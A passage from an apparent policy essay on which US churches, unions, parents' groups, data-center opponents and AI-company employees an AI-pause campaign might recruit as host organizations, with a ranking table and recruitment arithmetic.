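But limiting alliances doesn't keep out people with other aims, because they can join as individuals. A director of PauseAI Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other concerns with AI. He said the group still focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists. If it can keep that focus with members who have other priorities, it could probably also do so while working with a union that mainly cares about jobs.

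The opposing argument is that AI safety campaigners must go to union meetings, churches and town halls, and work with people whose reasons differ from theirs. Transformer similarly argues that the field may not achieve its goals without a broader base. The Memphis freeze group benefited from such an alliance, though it changed its petition to form one.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. PauseAI's restrictions mainly concern political parties, anti-AI groups and violent activists, and a parish or a nurses' local is usually none of these, so the rules don't explain why PauseAI has so few host organizations. A more likely reason is that building a relationship with one takes time and personal contacts, and PauseAI's organizers are already struggling to train the people who apply online.

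### Do missing hosts explain the small crowds?

A few hundred marchers is very few, given how many people say they take the danger seriously. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found in September 2026 that 64 percent of US voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The lack of host organizations might explain why so few people march, but other explanations are possible.

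One obstacle to recruitment may be that the threat is too abstract. Da Rui and Fournes suggest that the public may see AI safety as an "ally movement", which acts on behalf of others, in this case future generations. They expect it to grow faster once people see their own interests at stake. Some members already do, such as a man at the November march in London who said that superintelligence might arrive within a year or two.

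Nuclear war was also an abstract threat, because no American had lived through one, but people still came to the Central Park rally. It was less abstract than the threat from AI, though, since the missiles existed and people had seen pictures of Hiroshima. The comparison suggests that an abstract threat makes recruitment harder but does not rule out a large crowd.

Another possible reason AI marches are small is that voters care more about other issues, though this explains the absence of a million marchers more easily than the absence of 5,000. Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance, even after a sharp rise in September. That ranking matters a great deal to a politician but less to a march organizer, who needs only a small share of the public. London has about nine million people. If only one in a hundred cared intensely about AI, that would be 90,000 people, and a march of 300 would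 have attracted one in 300 of them.

Newness is a good explanation for Irreplaceable and Humans in Control, which both began in 2026, but a weaker one for PauseAI, which was nearly three years old when 300 people marched in London. The nuclear freeze held its mass march only 26 months after Forsberg published her "Call". However, Forsberg could start with peace groups that already had offices and mailing lists, so her advantage came partly from having hosts and allies.

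Money probably also matters. PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, under half of what the freeze campaign's national office spent in its best year. But most of the freeze's large donations came after it took off. Irreplaceable could afford paid organizers but drew only a small crowd in San Francisco, though it had been recruiting for just a few weeks.

WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) reports that nearly 200 students walked out of the Educational Center for the Arts, a small school in New Haven, Connecticut, in November 2026. Stop the AI Race had gathered about as many protesters from the whole San Francisco area in March. The school had used AI to make a poster celebrating a student named Gabriel, who was upset that an arts school would do this with his image. He contacted another student, and they planned a petition and then the walkout. The principal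 said that those who left would be marked absent.

The students' grievance was visible on a wall, and they saw one another every day. We can't tell from this case which mattered more, but it does show that people will make some sacrifice to protest about AI when both conditions hold. Such protests often stay local, however. Waging Nonviolence (2025) complained that earlier resistance to AI had dealt with particular harms without joining up into a wider movement.

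The best argument for the importance of hosts comes from the Dutch peace demonstration, where friends and neighbours did more than formal appeals to make sympathizers want to go. A Discord server can tell thousands of people about a march, but few of them will have a friend who expects to see them there. The October walkout is evidence that a long list of partners isn't enough to produce a crowd. It doesn't test whether more committed partners would, because there is no sign that the walkout's partners gave much more than their names. No AI pause group is yet known to have a host like the Tennessee anti-hunger chapter that gave half its monthly meetings to the nuclear freeze.

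These explanations also overlap. A nurses' union has an obvious reason to discuss software that monitors patients, but less obvious reason to discuss whether a company should train a larger model next year. If members find the threat remote, their leaders will hesitate to put it on the agenda. An abstract threat may therefore keep crowds small partly by making existing organizations less likely to host the movement.

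## Which existing organizations could an AI pause movement enlist?

Many churches and unions already have AI on their agendas, but most want safeguards rather than a pause. A parish that asks Congress to protect children from chatbots could get everything it wants while companies go on training larger models. Still, its members have already discussed AI, so a visiting organizer would not have to introduce the subject.

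How useful an organization could be to a pause movement depends on whether its members meet, whether they trust their leaders on AI, how well a pause fits its purpose, what resources it controls and how independent it is of AI companies. It also depends on what its leaders have asked for so far and whether they have contributed more than a signature.

### What has the Catholic Church asked for?

Pope Leo XIV has come closer to asking for a pause than the US bishops have. In May 2026 he called for robust regulation and a slowdown of AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) about the technology, according to The Korea Times' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, notes that he was talking about a pause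 long before the heads of several AI companies endorsed a slowdown that September. On 28 September Leo told reporters that experts' fears of AI going rogue were not "fake news", though he added that he wasn't in panic mode.

A pause also fits what the Vatican has said about other weapons and technologies. In Cyprus Mail's *For Pope Leo, the risk of an AI apocalypse* (2026), the priest Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, compares its warnings about the technology to earlier popes' calls for nuclear disarmament. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's chief diplomat, wants common international rules because he thinks no country can deal with AI alone.

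The US bishops have asked for less. In June 2025 they sent Congress a letter setting out principles for AI, which the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) announced in *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*. According to The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026), the letter's requests included human oversight of weapons and employment decisions, protection for children online and public accountability when governments use AI. A later ten-step list from the USCCB covers similar ground, with steps on privacy, work and international cooperation.

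On 16 September 2026 around 30 bishops met for two and a half hours with about seven experts from four technology companies. That day the bishops announced a task force on AI, led by Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese includes much of Silicon Valley. More than a dozen bishops then went to Congress to ask for "meaningful safety guardrails" and a law to protect children online, Angelus News reports.

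Cantú knows the argument for going further. At the bishops' November meeting he acknowledged fears, even among the bishops, that AI threatens humanity's existence, according to Angelus News' *Young adults, AI, migrants, racial justice and updated pro-life plan*. In *Humans must remain in control of AI, says bishop*, he told the reporter Gina Christian (2026) that time was short. But the work he described to the bishops was lobbying for "clear guardrails" and standing up for workers.

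The bishops have contributed resources as well as endorsements, though for safeguards rather than a pause. Their task force has eight bishops and three academic consultants, and they have changed their investment guidelines to rule out companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity. Mint's *US Catholic bishops new AI task force urges regulation, worker protections* points out that other Catholic institutions also use these guidelines, so the change could affect more money than the conference's own. There is no sign yet of ordinary Catholics acting in large numbers, but the task force plans to teach dioceses about AI, which could bring the subject to parishes.

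Because a Catholic bishop assigns priests and can have a letter read at every Mass, an organizer might try to win over a diocese instead of one parish. Suppose she has a one-in-ten chance of persuading a bishop after 400 hours of work, and his 50 parishes have 1,000 regular worshippers each. If more than 1.6 percent of the worshippers took part once he agreed, she would, on average, recruit people faster than by approaching strangers in the street. In the earlier example of a single congregation of 300, the break-even turnout was 8.9 percent.

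But there is no good evidence that parishioners followed their bishops during the freeze campaign, so the organizer would still need priests and parishioners to invite people themselves.

Parishes are largely independent of AI companies, since their money comes from the collection plate. But the companies pay the Church a lot of attention. Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the launch of the encyclical, and a column by Tim Higgins in Mint mentions a New York Times report that Anthropic had unsuccessfully lobbied the Vatican about whether AI could be conscious. If the report is right, it suggests that Anthropic cares about the Church's opinion and that the Vatican could turn the company down.

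### Are Protestant churches as interested?

The National Council of Churches supported the nuclear freeze, and its member denominations are obvious candidates to host a pause movement. Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026) reports that the council's board adopted statements on religious freedom, Cuba, voting rights and a proposal to livestream an execution at its annual gathering in October 2026. Attendees discussed AI at a breakfast, and the council plans a longer meeting on new technologies in early 2027. One large member, the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.), held a summit on AI in August 2026.

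These churches seem interested but have not settled on a demand. They may be easier to influence in early 2027 than after they agree on a list of safeguards.

Evangelical leaders have been more active. The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026. It had earlier lobbied on a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which it lists as work to protect state regulation. Its president, Walter Kim, reaffirmed a statement by leaders of several faiths at a summit in Athens in May. Its five principles, according to the NAE, are accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good.

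Some religious leaders mainly want AI companies to build a better product. At the Athens summit, researchers presented studies that found religious bias in AI systems. Church News' *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith* (2026) reports that Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, asked for AI with a "moral compass" and for people of many traditions to test models regularly. A person could want this and a pause too, but a church that helps companies test their models has some reason to want the next model built.

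Southern Baptists have discussed AI for longer than most. According to Baptist Press, their public-policy agency published a statement of principles in 2019, the denomination passed a resolution in 2023, and Baptist leaders produced the Brentwood Statement on AI in ministry before the 2026 annual meeting. The Brentwood Statement addresses questions such as how a pastor prepares a sermon, which have little to do with an international treaty.

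### Would unions oppose their partners?

The evidence of turnout is stronger for unions than for churches, because union members have already given up income in strikes partly about machines that might take their work. In 2023, members of SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, struck for 118 days, partly to stop studios from using digital copies of actors without consent and pay. In October 2024, tens of thousands of dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in a dispute over wages and automation.

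SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, wanted control over how its members' employers used technology. An actor who has won the right to refuse to be digitally copied has no remaining dispute with the company that makes the software, and the union has signed agreements with AI voice companies that accept its terms. To enlist the union for a pause, an organizer would have to persuade actors that a contract can't protect them from much more capable AI systems.

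Some unions also work with AI companies. In December 2023 the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, announced a partnership with Microsoft to share information about AI and bring workers' views into its development. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced a training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The AFT could presumably do without the money, which comes to less than $13 over five years for each of its about 1.8 million members. The partnership itself may matter more, because union staff who teach thousands of teachers to use these companies' products would find it awkward to campaign for stopping the next version. Despite the funding, the AFT has criticized the companies over children's safety.

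Nurses' unions look more promising. In April 2024 members of the California affiliate of National Nurses United rallied outside a Kaiser Permanente medical center in San Francisco to protest the company's use of AI. The union argues that employers should have to show that a tool is safe before they use it on patients. Supporters of a pause make much the same argument about frontier models, so a nurse could support a pause on the same principle. National Nurses United was also a partner in the October walkout for a freeze on AI development.

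The AFL-CIO as a whole would be much harder to enlist because its construction unions represent the electricians and pipefitters who build data centers. A pause on training larger models could reduce that work. Weapons workers faced a similar risk from the nuclear freeze. An organizer would probably do better with a nurses' local, which can decide to help without the electricians' approval.

### Who signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration?

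Some of these unions and churches have already signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which includes something close to a pause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered a coalition in New Orleans in January 2026 and published the coalition's principles in the declaration that March. One clause calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The declaration does not define superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.

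Both a supporter of an AI pause and someone who thinks that superintelligence is decades away and that companies should carry on until then could sign this clause. As with the freeze slogan, the two signers would disagree once someone had to decide the details, such as which model a company may not train. Another clause is less open to interpretation because it opposes AI designed to improve itself autonomously.

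These are two of the 33 principles in the published text, though Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34. The rest cover monopolies, chatbots for children, privacy, legal liability and much else. The signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so a union that signed to protect jobs has not clearly committed itself to banning anything.

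The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42 organizations. Most are campaign groups, foundations or research institutes, and some, such as PauseAI and ControlAI, already work on the dangers of advanced AI. Only the AFT and SAG-AFTRA are unions with their own members. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute is also listed, but it is a separate body that studies technology and work, and its listing is much less than an endorsement by the federation's unions.

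The religious signatures need the same careful reading. The Congress of Christian Leaders signed as an organization, but Kim, the NAE's president, signed as an individual, according to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, and the NAE's logo is not among the 42. His signature gives organizers a contact at the NAE, but its member denominations have promised nothing.

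It is unclear what the hosts have done since March to support the clause on superintelligence. They promised no money, staff or meetings when they signed. The institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising in five states, but it is already a movement organization, so this doesn't show that a host has contributed resources. The institute also reported that 83 percent of Americans in a poll agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Hardly anyone would object to that, so the figure is weak evidence of support for a ban.

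The coalition is still useful to a pause campaign. Its supporters range from Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. An organizer visiting an AFT local can say that the national union has already accepted the spirit of a ban on superintelligence, then ask the local to discuss that clause by itself. If the members vote for it, the movement will learn more than it would from another organization's endorsement.

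### Parents, neighbours and doctors

Parents' groups have a strong motive because some parents believe a chatbot contributed to their child's death. Several of these families have sued AI companies, and in September 2025 some testified before a Senate subcommittee. Parents RISE! and David's Legacy Foundation, which campaigns against cyberbullying, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. These groups' main demands are about products that children use, so a company could meet them by barring children from its chatbot and still train a far more powerful model.

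A school's parent-teacher association may be a better place for the movement to recruit than a national parents' group. Its members meet regularly and see one another at the school gate, though they may want to use their meetings to discuss school matters like the playground. The National PTA has accepted sponsorship from technology companies, including Google and Meta, but a local association can invite a speaker without consulting those companies.

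Local opponents of data centers have already filled meetings. Data Center Watch, which tracks them, counted 142 groups in 24 states and estimated that opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. The opponents include both Republicans and Democrats, and many complain about noise, water and electricity bills.

In December 2025 more than 200 environmental and community groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers. A moratorium would limit AI companies' computing power in the United States, so it could have some of the same effects as a pause. But many residents who oppose a data center would be satisfied if the company built it in another county and paid for its own power lines. Most of their groups exist to stop a particular project, so working with them would be closer to a coalition than to bloc recruitment, and a group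 may dissolve once it wins.

Doctors were some of the freeze campaign's best speakers. In 2023 Frederik Federspiel and several other doctors and public-health researchers called in *BMJ Global Health* for a moratorium on self-improving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks and can make itself more capable, but they wrote as individuals. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organization, asks for oversight and transparency when doctors use AI. In its own survey, about two-thirds of doctors used AI in their work in 2024, up from 38 percent a year earlier, which makes them harder to recruit against AI than against missiles.

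Scientific societies are a weaker source of marchers, since many members see one another only at an annual conference. Their opinion still matters, because governments that adopted the declaration's clause would need somebody to judge whether scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. A society of computer scientists would be an obvious body to ask, but many members of such societies build AI or depend on grants to study it, so the membership would probably be divided over a pause.

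### Could AI company employees act as a group?

Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" by late September 2026, according to Gina Christian (2026) in *Experts*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to set a deliberate pace for the automated development of frontier AI. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

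This is closer to a pause than anything the US bishops have asked for, and it comes from people who understand the technology. But setting a pace could mean anything from a delay of a few months to a halt of several years. The employees also signed individually, and those at rival companies share no meeting or treasurer.

Employees can act together inside a company. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023, within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him. Their threat shows that solidarity among AI workers can also help the head of a company against the people meant to restrain him.

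Employees are the least independent group considered here. AI companies pay their salaries, and many own shares that could lose much of their value in a pause. Amodei's signature makes it safer for his employees to sign, but they might behave differently if he opposed the next step. Even so, a few hundred researchers who refused to train a particular model could matter more than a much larger march. A pause movement probably needs them more as speakers and potential strikers than as marchers.

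### Are there fewer potential hosts than in 1982?

Unions and churches both include a smaller share of Americans than they did during the freeze. In the table below, the union figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the religious membership figures from Gallup polls. The membership totals for the National Council of Churches' denominations come from *Time* for 1982 and from the council for today.

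| | Early 1980s | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| **Union members** | 17.7 million (1983) | 14.3 million (2024) |
| **Share of employees in unions** | 20.1 percent (1983) | 9.9 percent (2024) |
| **National Council of Churches** | 40 million (1982) | about 30 million (2026) |
| **Adults who belong to a church, synagogue or mosque** | about 70 percent | 47 percent (2020) |

The decline looks smaller in absolute numbers. The United States had roughly 170 million adults in 1983 and 258 million in 2020, so Gallup's percentages work out to about 120 million congregation members in both years. The number of union members fell by about a fifth, while their share of employees halved. These organizations therefore still have plenty of members for a movement that needs a million people on the streets, but they are less useful than they were for reaching a majority of voters, because most adults no longer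 belong to a congregation.

The size of each congregation may matter more. Faith Communities Today, a series of surveys of US congregations, found that median attendance at worship fell from 137 in 2000 to 65 in 2020. In the earlier worked example, winning over a congregation of 300 took 40 hours and produced 0.45 participants per hour. With 65 active members and everything else unchanged, the rate falls to about 0.1, half the rate for recruiting strangers in the street. To do better than street recruiting, the organizer would have to win the pastor over in less than 20 hours. That may be possible, because a small church has fewer committees, but supper with the deacons takes just as long as it does at a large church.

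The National Council of Churches' 100,000 congregations average 300 people each, according to the council's figures. Many of those people rarely attend, so an organizer should ask how many come on an ordinary Sunday rather than how many are on the rolls.

Union membership has shifted toward government workers, which may suit an AI pause movement. About a third of union members worked for the government in 1983, and nearly half did in 2024. Teachers and city librarians may worry about AI without depending on an AI company for their wages. Their union leaders often have to deal with politicians, which could help the movement or make the leaders more cautious.

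### Why might a host refuse?

Many of the people a pause organizer would approach already use AI. Christian Today's *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds* describes a December 2025 survey of 442 US Protestant pastors. Only 13 percent did not use AI at all, and 24 percent had used it to draft or revise sermons. The survey's partner, Gloo, sells technology to churches, and pastors who answer online surveys may use computers more than other pastors do. Even so, an organizer can't assume that a pastor doesn't use AI.

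This obstacle is smaller than it looks, because a pause would stop companies from training more capable systems but would not affect existing ones. A pastor could keep using the program that helps with his research. People who build AI may also support a pause. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes a Catholic question-answering system, told Gina Christian that the calls for a slowdown were "reasonable" and "overdue". Members whose jobs depend on new models or data centers would be harder to persuade.

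Partisan division is a more serious problem, and it has become worse. Trump has called the danger a hoax and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy by his opponents. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that he planned to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". A pastor whose congregation includes both parties might have invited a speaker on AI in 2025 without much thought. Now some members could hear the invitation as criticism of the president, and the pastor might decide against it to avoid losing a few families.

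Bannon's support for the Pro-Human AI Declaration suggests that Trump does not speak for every conservative on this subject. So an organizer recruiting a conservative congregation might bring a conservative speaker, but the movement would have to let that speaker explain a pause in terms that some of its other partners dislike.

Competition with China can persuade even people who fear AI to oppose a pause. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, told Higgins that his congregation of about 150 was more anxious about AI than about any other subject in his roughly 50 years of preaching. He has warned them that "AI wants to be God", and he sees AI as part of the end times foretold in the Book of Revelation. But he agrees with Trump that the United States should not slow down and let China get ahead.

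More evidence of danger would probably not change Hutchinson's mind, since he already believes AI is dangerous. An organizer would have to show him how a treaty could bind China too and how each country could check that the other was complying. Freeze campaigners faced the same objection about the Soviet Union and answered much of it by calling for a "mutual" freeze. Calling for a mutual pause is less persuasive to people who doubt that anyone can detect a secret training run, so the organizer would need to explain to Hutchinson how detection would work technically.

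Finally, a host may agree and still do nothing because it has more pressing work. At their November meeting, the US bishops dealt with young adults, immigrants, racism and a new plan for opposing abortion, as well as AI. The National Council of Churches made four statements before it addressed AI. A parish council that meets monthly can spend two of its twelve meetings a year on a leaking roof.

Limited time is probably the most common reason, though people may give one of the others instead. An organizer can check whether time is the problem by asking for less. If the council won't spend an evening on AI but will let two members invite people after Mass, it was short of time. If it refuses that too, it probably has another objection.

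### Which hosts should come first?

The table ranks ten kinds of host organization for a US organizer who wants their members to join a campaign for an AI pause. "Fit" means how close the group's existing demands are to a pause. The last column gives the highest level of commitment the group has reached on any AI issue, because hardly any have committed to a pause. The ratings are rough judgments, and neighbouring ranks could easily change.

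| Host | Do members meet? | Trust in leaders on AI | Fit | Own resources | Independence from AI companies | Commitment so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Nurses' unions** | Yes, at work | High on patient safety | Good | Good | Good | Turnout over hospital AI; endorsement of a freeze |
| **2. Catholic parishes** | Weekly | Uncertain | Good in Rome, fair in the US | Good | Good | Bishops' resources, for safeguards |
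| **3. National Council of Churches congregations** | Weekly | Uncertain | Fair | Good | Good | Discussion only |
| **4. Data center opponents** | Often, during a dispute | High on local effects | Fair | Poor | Good | Turnout against local projects |
| **5. Actors' union** | Irregularly | High on digital copies | Fair | Good | Fair | Turnout over digital copies; endorsement of the declaration |
| **6. Parents' groups** | Monthly in some schools | High on children | Fair | Poor | Varies | Endorsement of the declaration |
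| **7. Teachers' unions** | Yes, at work | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Endorsement of the declaration; resources for AI training |
| **8. Evangelical and Baptist congregations** | Weekly | Uncertain | Poor | Good | Good | Endorsement of safeguards by some leaders |
| **9. Doctors' and scientific societies** | Mostly yearly | High | Fair | Good | Varies | Endorsement of safeguards |
| **10. AI company employees** | Daily, within each company | High | Good | No common funds | Poor | Individual signatures |

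Nurses come first because their national union has already endorsed a freeze and nurses have protested about AI before. This should raise both the chance that a union local's leaders agree and the share of members who follow them. But far more Catholics belong to parishes than nurses belong to unions, so parishes offer much more room to grow once an organizer has approached the willing locals, though some nurses will belong to both.

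Protestant congregations in the National Council of Churches rank above the actors, even though the actors have done more about AI, because the churches are still undecided and their members meet every week. Evangelical congregations rank low because of their current politics, although their members may fear AI more than any other group in the table and attend church more regularly than most.

The order would be different for another goal. If the movement needed a company to stop training a particular model, AI employees would come first. If it needed expert witnesses for a congressional hearing, the doctors and computer scientists would be more useful than a large group of parishioners.

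Several events could also change the ranking. The National Council of Churches might adopt a demand for a slowdown at its 2027 meeting, which would rank its congregations level with the Catholic parishes or above them. The US bishops might take up the pope's call for a slowdown. If the AFT ended its partnership with the AI companies, teachers would move up several places, since they work together every day and have a national union with money and staff. If China publicly supported a treaty proposal, that would remove Hutchinson's main objection, and perhaps that of many other evangelical pastors.

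A pause group could easily collect the most useful new evidence by offering the same evening talk to ten nurses' locals and ten parishes, then inviting both audiences to the same march. For each group, it would record the hours of work and the number of people who marched. If about the same amount of work brought three nurses from each local and twenty parishioners from each parish, the first two rows of the table should change places.
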